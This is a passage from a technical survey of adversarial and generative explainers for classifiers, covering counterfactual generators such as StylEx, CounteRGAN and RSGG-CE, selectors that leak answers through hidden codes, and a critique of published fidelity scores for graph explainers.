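The search selects the pupils first and removes cats A and B. For cat C, the ears have the largest effect, so the search selects them next and stops. The open mouth has the second-largest average effect, but the search never lists it. The resulting list is short and covers the images, but a feature missing from it may still matter to f.

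To explain a single image, StylEx can rank the selected coordinates by their effect on that image. It can also combine them, each time adding the coordinate that moves f's score furthest, until f's answer changes.

The main automatic test counts how many of 1,000 random images change class when StylEx alters up to ten attributes. The table compares the full method with two weaker versions, both of which use an ordinary StyleGAN2 trained without f. One uses AttFind to choose coordinates by their effect on f, and the other chooses them by how much their values differ between the classes.

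| Classifier | Full StylEx | AttFind, no f in training | Coordinates that differ between classes, no f in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age, as perceived | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender, as perceived | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

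Nearly all of the improvement on faces comes from AttFind. A coordinate can differ strongly between young and old faces but have little effect on f, and the only way to find this out is to run f on altered images. On leaves and retinas, training the generator with f also helps a lot. The generator trained without f produced only healthy-looking retinas, so altering its coordinates could not show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes changes f's answer for only a quarter of the images, while changing 40 changes it for 94%.

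These percentages measure how often f's answer actually changed, so they show that changing the selected attributes is enough to change the answer on generated images, but not that f responds to the feature a person would name. A coordinate that adds glasses might also darken the skin around the eyes, and f might respond to the darkening.

### Generators that output only the change

A generator that redraws the whole image can easily alter details by accident. A generator can instead output only a change, G(x), which is added to the input, so the original stays unchanged wherever G(x) is zero. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhao, 2020) applied this to handwritten digits, letters and Chinese characters. Its system, FRACE, marks the strokes to erase in red and the strokes to add in blue. For example, turning a 7 into a 4 means erasing the top bar and adding a vertical line on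 the left.

FRACE combines an adversarial loss and a cycle loss with a term for f's score and a penalty on the size of the change. It produces about 201 explanations per second, compared with 6 to 85 for three earlier methods, because it needs only one pass through the generator. Zhao judges the explanations' quality by eye and doesn't report how often f's answer changes. The method did noticeably worse on photographs of birds.

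Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2020), in *CounteRGAN*, published a simpler loss a few months later. It works on images and on tables of numbers, such as the details of a loan applicant. With f_t for f's score for the desired class t, the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] + E[log(1 − f_t(x + G(x)))] + α‖G(x)‖₁ + β‖G(x)‖₂²

The first two terms form an ordinary adversarial loss. By themselves they have a useless solution, G(x) = 0, because an unchanged input is perfectly realistic. The third term rules this out by rewarding changes that raise f_t. The last two penalise the size of the change. The α-term tends to set small changes to exactly zero, so fewer pixels or columns change, while the β-term mainly discourages large changes.

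The third term's pull on the logit for class t is proportional to f_t, the model's score for the desired class, so the pull is 99 times stronger at a score of 0.99 than at 0.01. The term therefore helps training little at the start, when the answer still has to change. Once the answer has changed, the term keeps pushing the input further into the new class, and only the discriminator and the size penalties limit that push. The loss −log f_t, which FRACE uses, pulls hardest when the score is low and weakens as the score rises.

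Nemirovsky and colleagues report that, on two datasets, CounteRGAN produces more realistic results than two existing search methods, raises f's score at least as well, and makes changes that are at least as easy to act on. They judge how easy changes are to act on by their size and number, which they admit is imperfect, since even a small change to someone's age is impossible. They report a speedup of more than 50 to more than 90,000 times in the abstract, but of two to seven orders of magnitude, or up to ten million times, in the introduction. Both figures compare one pass through a trained generator with a new search for every input.

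### When f's gradients are unavailable

A customer or an outside auditor can often query a model but not see inside it. For this case, Nemirovsky and colleagues drop the third term and instead weight the real examples by f's score:

Σ f_t(x_i) log D(x_i) / Σ f_t(x_i) + (1/N) Σ log(1 − D(x_i + G(x_i))) + size penalties

Among the real examples, an applicant whom f scores at 0.9 for approval now counts nine times as much as one it scores at 0.1. Training needs f's scores only for the real data, so f never has to run on a generated example.

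The proof follows that of the original GAN. With a perfect discriminator and a sufficiently powerful generator, the altered inputs end up with the distribution

p_t(x) ∝ f_t(x) · p_data(x)

So f does influence the adversarial loss here, through the choice of real examples, but even an ideal generator can still produce inputs that f rejects. Suppose f scores 80% of applicants at 0.1 for approval and the other 20% at 0.9. The two groups' weights are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. After normalising, 31% of the ideal generator's "counterfactuals" would be applicants whom f scores at 0.1 and still rejects.

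The guarantee also applies to the outputs as a collection, so it doesn't determine which output belongs to which input, the same problem as in the earlier example of swapped explanations. The size penalties should help by favouring outputs close to their own inputs, but they aren't part of the proof.

### Adding and removing edges

For graphs, the change is a set of edges to add or remove. An earlier adaptation, G-CounteRGAN, treated the table of edges as a black-and-white image and processed it with an image network. This works badly because the nodes are listed in an arbitrary order, so entries next to each other in the table may describe nodes that aren't neighbours in the graph.

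*Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo, 2023) uses message passing in both networks instead. The system, RSGG-CE, gives every pair of nodes a number between −1 and 1 and adds it to the pair's entry in the table of edges. A positive number for an unconnected pair means a possible new edge, and a negative number for a connected pair means a possible removal.

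To explain graphs in class c, the discriminator's real examples are graphs that f assigns to another class. With g for a generated graph, the printed loss is

Σ_{real} log D(x) + Σ_{g with f(g) ≠ c} log D(g) + Σ_{all g} log(1 − D(g))

The middle sum includes only generated graphs that succeed in changing f's answer. If the discriminator maximises all three sums, its best response is easy to work out. Say a graph occurs a times among the real examples and b times among the generated ones. If f leaves the graph in class c, it can't be among the real examples, only the last sum applies, and the best D is 0. If f assigns it to another class, the best value is

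D = (a + b) / (a + 2b)

which is at least 1/2 even when a = 0. Every failed counterfactual thus gets the lowest possible score, while every successful one gets at least 1/2, however unrealistic it is. This discriminator would learn a good deal about f and be lenient about realism. The accompanying text describes all generated graphs as fake examples, which doesn't fit the middle sum well, so the code may differ from the formula.

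The generator gives probabilities rather than a finished graph, so producing an explanation takes a second step. RSGG-CE first uses these probabilities to decide at random which existing edges to keep. It then goes through the unconnected pairs of nodes one at a time, decides whether to connect each, and runs f after every decision. It stops as soon as f's answer changes, and returns the original graph if that never happens. A tree with 28 nodes has 351 unconnected pairs, so this can take up to 351 runs of f.

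Prado-Romero and colleagues tested RSGG-CE on a version of Tree-Cycles in which f classifies whole graphs by whether they contain a cycle. Each of the 500 graphs has 28 nodes and at most three cycles. Their second dataset, ASD, consists of graphs made from brain scans of people with and without autism. Nodes are brain regions, and edges join regions that are active together. The table gives the share of graphs for which each method changed f's answer, and the average number of edits.

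| Method | Tree-Cycles: answer changed | Tree-Cycles: edits | ASD: answer changed | ASD: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 49.6% | 27.6 | 46.3% | 655.7 |
| CLEAR | 50.4% | 61.7 | 55.4% | 1,479.1 |
| G-CounteRGAN | 50.4% | 182.4 | 52.9% | 3,183.7 |
| RSGG-CE | 88.5% | 11.0 | 60.3% | 234.9 |

RSGG-CE performs far better than the other methods on Tree-Cycles. CF² can only remove edges, so it can break cycles but not create them. If the two classes are about equally common, it can succeed on only about half of the graphs, which matches its result. CLEAR, which generates graphs with an autoencoder, and G-CounteRGAN can add edges but do no better than CF².

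However, RSGG-CE's 11 edits are many more than the task requires. Adding one edge to a tree creates a cycle. The other graphs have at most three cycles, and removing one edge from each cycle turns them into trees. A reader who saw 11 edits could not tell which one mattered. Prado-Romero and colleagues claim that the method keeps changes as small as possible, but no term in the loss measures the size of the change, and they leave adding such a term to future work.

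The ASD results are weaker. RSGG-CE changes f's answer for 60% of the scans, only five percentage points more than CLEAR. In the examples that Prado-Romero and colleagues show, CF² removes the entire graph. If it usually does this, an average scan has around 650 edges, and RSGG-CE changes about a third as many. The target model is right for only 77% of the scans.

### What each discriminator compares

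The methods give their discriminators different information, and they limit the change in different ways.

| Method | What the discriminator compares | How f enters | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | Real and altered images, each with a bin of f's score | Bins, and a penalty on the gap from the requested score | Reconstruction and cycle losses |
| StylEx | Real images and copies | Input to the generator, a penalty on copies that f scores differently, and the search | Altering a few style coordinates |
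| FRACE | Real and altered images, with a second output that predicts the class | Penalty on f's score | Cycle loss and size penalty |
| Van Looveren and colleagues | Real inputs with f's answer, altered inputs with the requested answer | Labels, and a penalty on f's answer | Size penalty, and a cycle loss except on tables |
| CounteRGAN | Real and altered inputs, without labels | Penalty on f's score | Size penalties |
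| CounteRGAN without gradients | Real inputs weighted by f's score, and altered inputs | Weights | Size penalties |
| RSGG-CE | Real graphs that f puts in another class, and altered graphs | Choice of real graphs, and a check on generated ones | Stopping at the first success |

The first version of CounteRGAN trains its generator without labels, so an altered input only has to look like some real input, possibly one of its original class. Training with labels requires the altered input to look like inputs that f assigns to the new class.

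An experiment by Van Looveren and colleagues illustrates the second kind. They used 5,000 electrocardiogram recordings of single heartbeats from a patient with severe heart failure, and a classifier that separates normal from abnormal beats with 99% accuracy. They compared their generator with CFProto, which searches for each counterfactual separately and has no discriminator. They measured realism with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is close to zero when their distributions match.

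| Measure (lower is better) | CFProto | Generator with labelled discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from all real heartbeats | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Distance within the normal class | 0.22 | 0.096 |
| Distance within the abnormal class | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Size of the change | 0.45 | 0.57 |

CFProto makes smaller changes, and its heartbeats are slightly closer to real ones overall. But they still resemble their original class, even though f now assigns them to the other one. Van Looveren and colleagues consider this a defect and compare such changes to adversarial perturbations, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier. They are right if the user is a doctor who wants to know what an abnormal heartbeat looks like. Someone checking f might prefer CFProto's result, because a normal-looking heartbeat that f classifies as abnormal exposes a weakness in f. A discriminator with labels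 trains the generator to avoid these cases, much as GIN-Graph's discriminator would favour a perfect House-X over its lookalikes.

Realism can also make a change larger. On census data, where f predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Van Looveren and colleagues' generator changed only about two of the eight categorical columns on average. But one of its counterfactuals turns an unmarried 20-year-old high-school graduate into a married 54-year-old with a bachelor's degree, and raises his working week from 35 to 63 hours and his capital gains from zero to $14,844. The predicted probability of a low income falls from 1.0 to 0.03.

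Some of these changes have to go together, since someone listed as a husband must also be listed as married. The generator may have made others only because older, educated, married people with capital gains are common among high earners in the data. The target model might have changed its answer because of the capital gains alone. Reversing the changes one at a time and running f again would help test this, provided that f responds reliably to partly altered inputs.

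## Can the adversary test faithfulness instead of realism?

The discriminators described so far compare explanations with examples labelled real. An adversary can also search for explanations that score well without showing anything f relies on. The risk of such explanations is greatest when the explainer's training includes a second network that is trained on its explanations.

In many explainers for images and text, the generator is a selector that keeps part of the input and hides the rest. One way to check the selection is to run f on the visible part, but f may respond unreliably because such inputs differ from its training data. Some designs therefore train another network, the predictor, to reproduce f's answer from the visible part. The selector's loss is low when the predictor succeeds, so training rewards any signal that helps the predictor, including one carried by the choice of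 features itself.

### Answers hidden in the selection

Suppose f classifies 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits as 0 or 1, and the corners are blank in every image. The selector may keep one pixel, and all hidden pixels get a special value that no real pixel has. The selector keeps the top-left pixel when f outputs 0 and the top-right pixel when f outputs 1. The predictor then reproduces f's output every time by detecting which corner is visible. The explanations are perfect by this measure, even though f could use neither corner.

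Such a code also works for more classes. Choosing one pixel out of 784 can transmit log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that joint training favours this kind of code. They showed that the best selector keeps at most one feature per input when the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalises every selected feature. They also found such a code in practice with L2X, a 2018 explainer that trains its selector and predictor together. Limited to one pixel per image on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image.

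Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. In one synthetic dataset, the label depends on x₁ and x₂ if x₁₁ is negative, and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. A selector can leave out x₁₁ and pass only the relevant group to the predictor, because the choice of group already indicates which rule applies. On three datasets of this kind, L2X selected x₁₁ in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

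Training a new predictor on the selections would not expose a code, because the new predictor could learn it too. Jethani and colleagues therefore train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections that show each feature with probability one half. These selections don't depend on the image, so they contain no code. In the corner example, an ideal evaluator would give each digit a probability of 50%.

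Their explainer, REAL-X, uses the same idea during training:

predictor: maximise E[log q(y | random part of x)]

selector: maximise E[log q(y | selected part of x)] − λ · (number of selected features)

Here q is the predictor's probability for the answer y. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two can't develop a code. The table shows the results on MNIST. INVASE is another jointly trained explainer, and BASE-X is a version of REAL-X in which the predictor learns from the selector's choices.

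| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

An evaluator that always answered 1, the most common digit in the test set, would also score about 11.4%. EVAL-X's exact score may be unreliable, because the random selections it trains on show around 392 pixels, so it has practically never seen an image with only one. But a single pixel can't plausibly identify a digit 96% of the time, so L2X must be using a code.

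This comparison favors REAL-X because its predictor learns the same way as EVAL-X. The comparison with BASE-X is still informative because REAL-X and BASE-X differ mainly in joint training. REAL-X also selected x₁₁ every time on the synthetic datasets, but it selected more irrelevant features. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the next best, although this ranking mainly measures plausibility.

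Another remedy restricts what the selector can see. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) proposes a selector that reveals features in rounds, bases each choice only on values it has already revealed, and can't take a choice back. The paper proves that such a selector can't encode anything about the hidden features. In the example with the corners, the first choice would have to be the same for every image (or random). The selector would also have to reveal x₁₁ before using it to choose between the two groups. The disadvantage is that every feature the selector inspects becomes part of the explanation, even if it turns out to be useless.

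The graph explainers discussed earlier are less exposed to this problem when they run f itself on the explanation, because f's weights are fixed and it can't learn a code. In ACGAN-GNNExplainer, however, the generator and discriminator learn together, so they could still develop a code for the class.

### An adversary that reads the rest

If the selector keeps only a corner pixel, the digit is still visible in the part it leaves out. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, use this to catch codes. They train an adversary to predict f's answer from the unselected features, and train the selector to make it fail. With x_S for the selected features, x_R for the rest and y for f's output, the aim is

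maximise I(x_S ; y) − I(x_R ; y)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The weights of f stay fixed, and three other networks learn in alternation. If L_S is the predictor's loss on the selected features and L_R the adversary's loss on the rest, then

predictor and adversary: minimise L_S + L_R

selector: minimise L_S − L_R

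In the corner example, the predictor reads the code and the adversary reads the digit, so their losses and the selector's are all close to 0. Suppose instead that the selector keeps every stroke that distinguishes a 0 from a 1, and that the two digits are equally common. The predictor's loss is still 0, but the adversary can do no better than chance, so its loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The selector's loss falls to −0.69, so the code is no longer the best solution.

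Liang and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 IMDB film reviews. The target model f is a convolutional network that classifies a review as positive or negative with 88.6% accuracy, and each explanation consists of ten words. They then removed parts of their method one at a time. The table gives the percentage of reviews in which each prediction matches f's classification of the whole review.

| Version | f, from the ten words | Trained predictor, from the ten words | f, from the rest | Trained predictor, from the rest |
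|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.5 | 98.7 | 59.1 | 81.8 |
| Without the adversary | 78.3 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Without f's output as an input to the selector | 92.5 | 92.0 | 54.3 | 79.8 |

The second row is what one would expect if the ten words were a code for f's answer. A trained predictor recovers that answer from the words almost perfectly, but f itself often gives a different answer when it sees only those words. Removing them changes f's answer in just 2.4% of reviews. With the adversary, removing the ten words changes it in 41% of reviews, compared with 20% for the best of the eight other explainers.

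This is good evidence that the adversary helps, and it doesn't rest on a trained predictor's accuracy alone. However, the 98.5% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selector receives f's answer as an input. If f classified a mixed review as positive, the selector can pick ten favourable words from it. Those words may be enough to make f answer "positive" even if they weren't the ones that led f to classify the full review that way. Agreement drops to 92.5% when the selector doesn't receive f's answer.

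Liang and colleagues also offer a theorem about codes. The adversary sees the gaps in the input, so it can read the pattern of selected and unselected features as well as the remaining words. If the rest of the input, gaps included, gave no information about f's answer, the pattern couldn't encode that answer either. Training only pushes in this direction, and in the experiments it doesn't get very far. On the reviews, a trained predictor still recovers f's answer from the rest 82% of the time. On images the figures are higher:

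| Task and share of pixels selected | f, from the selected pixels | f, from the rest | Trained predictor, from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 or 8, 3% | 99.0 | 74.7 | 99.7 |
| Two types of clothing, 8% | 97.8 | 66.7 | 99.7 |
| Gorilla or zebra, 10% | 83 | 98 | 93 |

The high figures show that the theorem's condition doesn't hold, but they don't prove that the selector uses a code, because removing a tenth of a zebra probably leaves plenty of stripes. Complete independence between the pattern and f's answer would also be an odd requirement for images, because a selection that follows the outline of an 8 reveals the digit even if the selector uses no code.

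People could at least infer sentiment from the selected words. Liang and colleagues showed 20 Tencent employees only the ten words selected from each of 500 reviews and asked them to guess the sentiment. Their guesses matched f's predictions 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the next-best explainer. The match would have been much lower if the explainer had used a code made of commas and articles, but words that people find convincing need not be the ones f used.

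### Text classifiers that select their own evidence

Researchers working on text had already used this kind of adversary for a different purpose. In their systems, the selector picks a few words and the predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Both learn from the dataset's labels, and there is no target model f, so the selections describe the evidence available to a new classifier and don't explain a fixed model. These systems are relevant because they show how selectors evade an adversary.

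In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe a selector that encodes the class much as in the corner example, by keeping the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. Their adversary is trained to predict the label from the words left out. Training penalizes the selector until the adversary's loss exceeds the predictor's by a fixed margin. They also tested a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses this prediction when choosing words.

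Their main data are beer reviews labelled with the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance. The table shows results with 10% of the words selected. Precision is the share of selected words that lie in passages people marked as about appearance. The last column comes from a harder version of the task, in which the reviews contain only sentences about appearance and the selector keeps about eight words.

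| Selector | Accuracy | Precision | Harder task: accuracy from the left-out words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 82.1% | 86.1% | 74.6% |
| Basic, with adversary | 83.5% | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.1% | 68.4% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the label first, with adversary | 86.2% | 85.7% | 73.6% |

The selector that predicts the label first gives the highest accuracy, nearly matching the full text's 87.6%. But its precision is poor, and on the harder task, the words it leaves out are almost as informative as the whole text, which gives 87.1%. For a review that called a beer cloudy and "pretty gross", this selector kept a full stop, the word "looks" and two uses of "no". With the adversary, it kept "cloudy" and "pretty gross". Giving the selector the answer evidently makes it more likely to use codes, so the method of Liang and colleagues, which also does this, calls for caution.

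An adversary that reads the left-out words can't catch every code. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, give a counterexample with four film reviews. The following version works in the same way:

| Review | Class | Selected | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | Positive | good | The film was |
| The film was not bad | Positive | The, bad | film was not |
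| The film was not good | Negative | The, good | film was not |
| The film was bad | Negative | bad | The film was |

The selector uses "The" as a code for "not", but never selects the word "not" itself. The predictor can learn this code and classify all four reviews correctly. The adversary does no better than chance, because each left-out text occurs once in each class. The pattern of selected positions is also independent of the class, as the theorem of Liang and colleagues requires. If the target model f is fixed, running it on the selected words would probably reveal the problem, because f has not learned the code and would classify "The good" as positive.

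*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses an adversary that also selects words. To find evidence for "negative", one selector picks words from negative reviews, while a rival picks words from positive reviews that could pass for evidence of "negative". A discriminator is trained to tell which selector made each selection, while the first selector is trained to help it and the rival to fool it.

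A rival can copy a word only as often as the word occurs in its own reviews. If the first selector chooses commas, and 90% of both positive and negative reviews contain one, the rival can choose commas just as often and the discriminator can do no better than chance. If "awful" appears in 20% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones, and the first selector chooses it whenever possible, the rival can match only a tenth of those choices. With equally common classes, the best discriminator attributes "awful" to the first selector with a probability of 0.20/0.22 = 0.91. The first selector therefore does best by choosing words that are much more common in negative reviews. Chang and colleagues prove this assuming that words occur independently within each class and that the selectors choose each word separately, which excludes phrases such as "not good".

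Codes can also arise when the selector hasn't already worked out the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that selection is a form of sampling and can create a correlation that the original data don't contain. Suppose every review has a comma, but early in training the selector happens to pick it in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. If the classes are balanced, a review whose comma is selected now has a 60% chance of being positive. The predictor learns this, which rewards the selector for making the difference larger. Liu and colleagues attack the predictor to detect such correlations and train it not to rely on them. They report better results than other recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

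### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues set out to prove how informative the selected features are. They borrow from the Merlin–Arthur protocol, a model from the theory of computation in which an untrusted prover supplies evidence to a verifier. Their system has three parts:

- Arthur is a classifier that sees only a selected part of the input. It answers with one of two classes or "don't know".
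- Merlin is a selector that tries to get the correct class from Arthur.
- Morgana is a selector that works on the same inputs and tries to get the wrong class.

Arthur can't see which selector a feature came from, so the corner code fails. If Arthur answers 0 for a top-left pixel and 1 for a top-right one, Morgana can select the top-right pixel in every image of a 0. Arthur then does better to answer "don't know" for both corners, and Merlin can no longer use the code.

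The proof uses two error rates that can be measured on test data. In each class, Arthur fails to give the right answer on at most a share ε_c of Merlin's selections, and gives the wrong class on at most a share ε_s of Morgana's. The quantity of interest is the precision of Merlin's features. If Merlin selects a certain loop from an image of a 6, the precision of that loop is the share of 6s among all images that contain it. On average over Merlin's selections,

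precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, and κ and α are explained below. With ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.02 and all three constants equal to 1, the precision is at least 0.93. If the two classes are equally common, the features then provide on average at least 0.63 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class. The guaranteed precision falls to 0.84 if κ/α is 6, and to 0.44 if κ/α is 50. A guarantee of 0.44 is worthless because even a blank corner has a precision of 0.5.

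The constant α compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's. It is the rate at which Morgana finds a usable feature of the kind Merlin relies on, divided by Merlin's rate. If Morgana searches poorly, ε_s will be low even when Arthur is easy to fool, and a small α corrects for this.

The constant κ measures a problematic kind of correlation between features, which Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with 14 pictures for which κ is 6. One class has six pictures that each show a different single fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a single fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin can use any fish to signal the first class and any fruit to signal the second. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the other two. But each fish occurs once in each class, so its precision is only 0.5.

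Nobody can currently calculate κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α stay within a constant factor. As evidence, they offer experiments on pairs of MNIST digits, where the measured precision was always above their bound. The bound was close for large selections and loose for very small ones. They say the assumption needs testing on other data.

Another of their experiments tests whether the system can hide a bias. They trained Arthur on census data to accept only men. Merlin could show one feature per person and was penalised for showing "sex". They removed marital status and relationship from the data, because Merlin could otherwise have used "husband" in place of "male". When training ignored Morgana, Merlin hid the bias by showing education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated successfully. When Arthur had to resist Morgana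 at least 90% of the time, Merlin showed "sex" despite the penalty. Under a higher penalty, Merlin hid it again, but accuracy dropped to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to a frozen target model, mainly because Arthur learns during training to resist Morgana. The inequality holds for any Arthur, so one could use f as Arthur and measure both error rates. But an ordinary two-class model has no "don't know" option. Shown only a blank corner that looks the same in every image, it must give the same answer each time, which is wrong for an entire class. Morgana can therefore always succeed in one class, which makes ε_s equal to 1. With the other values as before, the guaranteed precision is again 0.44. Retraining f to resist Morgana would produce a different model, and training a separate Arthur to imitate f would explain Arthur rather than f.

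Even high precision wouldn't show which features f relies on. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that informative features can reflect spurious correlations in the original data. In the earlier example of a model that relies on chlorine, suppose nearly all molecules with a nitro group also contain chlorine. A nitro group would then predict f's answer almost perfectly, even though f doesn't use it. The trained predictors in REAL-X and in the method of Liang and colleagues could have the same problem, because they also learn which features occur with an answer. To find out which of the two f uses, one has to remove each separately and run f on what remains.

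## Do the published scores show that graph explanations are faithful?

The published scores for GANExplainer and ACGAN-GNNExplainer come from removing part of a graph and running f on the rest. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. Two of the scores are the same result under different names, and several leads depend on one or two test cases. A more basic problem is that f's output may be unpredictable when parts of the graph are missing.

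### Two columns, one result

The pattern noted earlier, in which Fidelity-minus and explanation accuracy add up to a constant, holds on all four datasets in the ACGAN-GNNExplainer paper. Li and colleagues report 80 pairs of these scores, for four explainers at five explanation sizes on each dataset. Apart from rounding, all but one pair add up to the constant for their dataset.

| Dataset | Fidelity-minus plus accuracy | As a share of test cases |
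|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.9412 | 32 of 34 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.9714 | 34 of 35 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.8710 | 378 of 434 |
| NCI1 | 0.8710 | 358 of 411 |

We would expect this if Fidelity-minus were c − a, where c is f's accuracy on the whole graphs and a is its accuracy on the explanations alone. Adding a to Fidelity-minus would then always give c. We could calculate Fidelity-minus from the accuracy, and the explainer with the best accuracy would also have the best Fidelity-minus. Li and colleagues present the two scores as separate evidence of accuracy and sufficiency, but they are the same result reported in two ways.

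The exception is ACGAN-GNNExplainer on NCI1 with 90% of the edges, where the sum is 0.8700. Neither of the two scores corresponds to a whole number of molecules out of 411, so they may come from a copying error or from averaging several runs.

As explained earlier, such sums suggest that both scores use the dataset's labels, although the printed formula for accuracy implies the use of f's own answers. The paper doesn't link to code that could confirm this.

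If it is correct, an explainer can get a perfect score and still fail on some graphs. With nine edges on BA-Shapes, ACGAN-GNNExplainer has an accuracy of 1.000, so f classifies all 34 explanations correctly, but it classifies only 32 of the whole graphs correctly. In the other two cases, f's answer for the explanation differs from its answer for the whole graph, which the explanation is supposed to account for.

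The uncertainty is much larger for the molecules. On NCI1, when explanations keep half the edges, f classifies 270 of ACGAN-GNNExplainer's 411 explanations correctly, compared with 245 of GNNExplainer's. f gives the same answer for the explanation as for the whole molecule in 53% to 79% of cases for ACGAN-GNNExplainer and 47% to 73% for GNNExplainer, depending on how the correctly classified explanations overlap with the 358 whole molecules that f gets right. These ranges overlap so much that the scores don't show which method reproduces f's answers more often.

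### Leads of one or two nodes

On the synthetic datasets, almost all scores are multiples of 1/34 or 1/35. The table converts ACGAN-GNNExplainer's accuracies back into numbers of nodes and compares them with the best competitor at each size.

| Dataset and method | Smallest size | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (34 nodes), ACGAN-GNNExplainer | 27 | 29 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
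| BA-Shapes, best competitor | 32 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Tree-Cycles (35 nodes), ACGAN-GNNExplainer | 34 | 35 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| Tree-Cycles, best competitor | 34 | 34 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Each of its two leads is one node. GANExplainer's four leads on BA-Shapes are also small, at between one and two nodes each. One of its scores, 0.9853, would be 33.5 nodes out of 34, so it must be an average or come from a different number of test cases.

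GNNExplainer's scores, like Gem's, differ between the two papers. With eight edges on Tree-Cycles, it succeeds on 25 nodes in the GANExplainer paper and 28 in the ACGAN-GNNExplainer paper. That three-node difference is larger than any lead on BA-Shapes. GANExplainer's leads on Tree-Cycles are more convincing, since four of the five are between four and nine nodes.

The molecule datasets have larger test sets, but the differences are still modest. ACGAN-GNNExplainer's largest lead in accuracy is the 25 molecules on NCI1. If the two methods had been tested on separate samples, this lead would be 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were tested on the same molecules, so a paired comparison might be more conclusive, but it would require both methods' results for each molecule.

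### Training on the test criterion

Explanation accuracy measures nearly the same thing as the f-term that both adversarial explainers minimise in training. On the molecule datasets, the test graphs are new to the generator, so a high score shows that its training generalises. But it doesn't show that the selected edges are the ones f used, because many other subgraphs may preserve f's prediction too.

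GNNExplainer uses the same criterion in its search, so the comparison with it is fair in this respect. Gem isn't trained on that criterion, so any lead over Gem may come partly from training on the test criterion.

Fidelity-plus is a more independent test, because neither adversarial method trains on the graph that remains after removing the explanation. On NCI1, ACGAN-GNNExplainer has the highest Fidelity-plus at every size, by 7 to 11 molecules at the four smaller sizes and by 29 at the largest. On Mutagenicity, it leads by 15 and 10 molecules at two sizes and is within about two molecules of the best competitor at the other three. These results are the best evidence of faithfulness in the paper's tables, provided that f gives sensible predictions for what remains of a molecule.

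### When f sees only part of a graph

There is good reason to doubt that a high Fidelity-plus score shows an explanation is faithful. NCI1's two classes are about the same size. Suppose the classifier f gave the same answer for every graph left after removing the explanation's edges, because those graphs were unlike its training data. It would be right about half the time, and Fidelity-plus would be about 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37. ACGAN-GNNExplainer's scores are between 0.39 and 0.47, so this effect could account for most of each score. Removing the same number of random edges would show how much the choice of edges matters, but the tables don't include that comparison.

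A fragment of a graph is an off-distribution input. It may have too few edges, disconnected pieces or atoms with impossible numbers of bonds, and nothing in training determines how f should classify it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*. They used TR3, a synthetic dataset of 3,000 graphs, each a random tree with a house, cycle or crane motif attached. Their classifier correctly classified one graph as a house graph, but the house motif alone scored 0.21 for that class. A different subgraph, with less of the relevant structure, scored 0.70.

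This happens often enough to affect the averages. The mean score falls from 0.958 for whole TR3 graphs to 0.438 for the planted motifs alone. For MNIST digits represented as 75-node graphs, it falls from 0.982 to 0.408. An explainer that always found the expected subgraph would therefore score poorly on Fidelity-minus, and worse than one that found subgraphs f happened to classify correctly.

### Filling in the missing part

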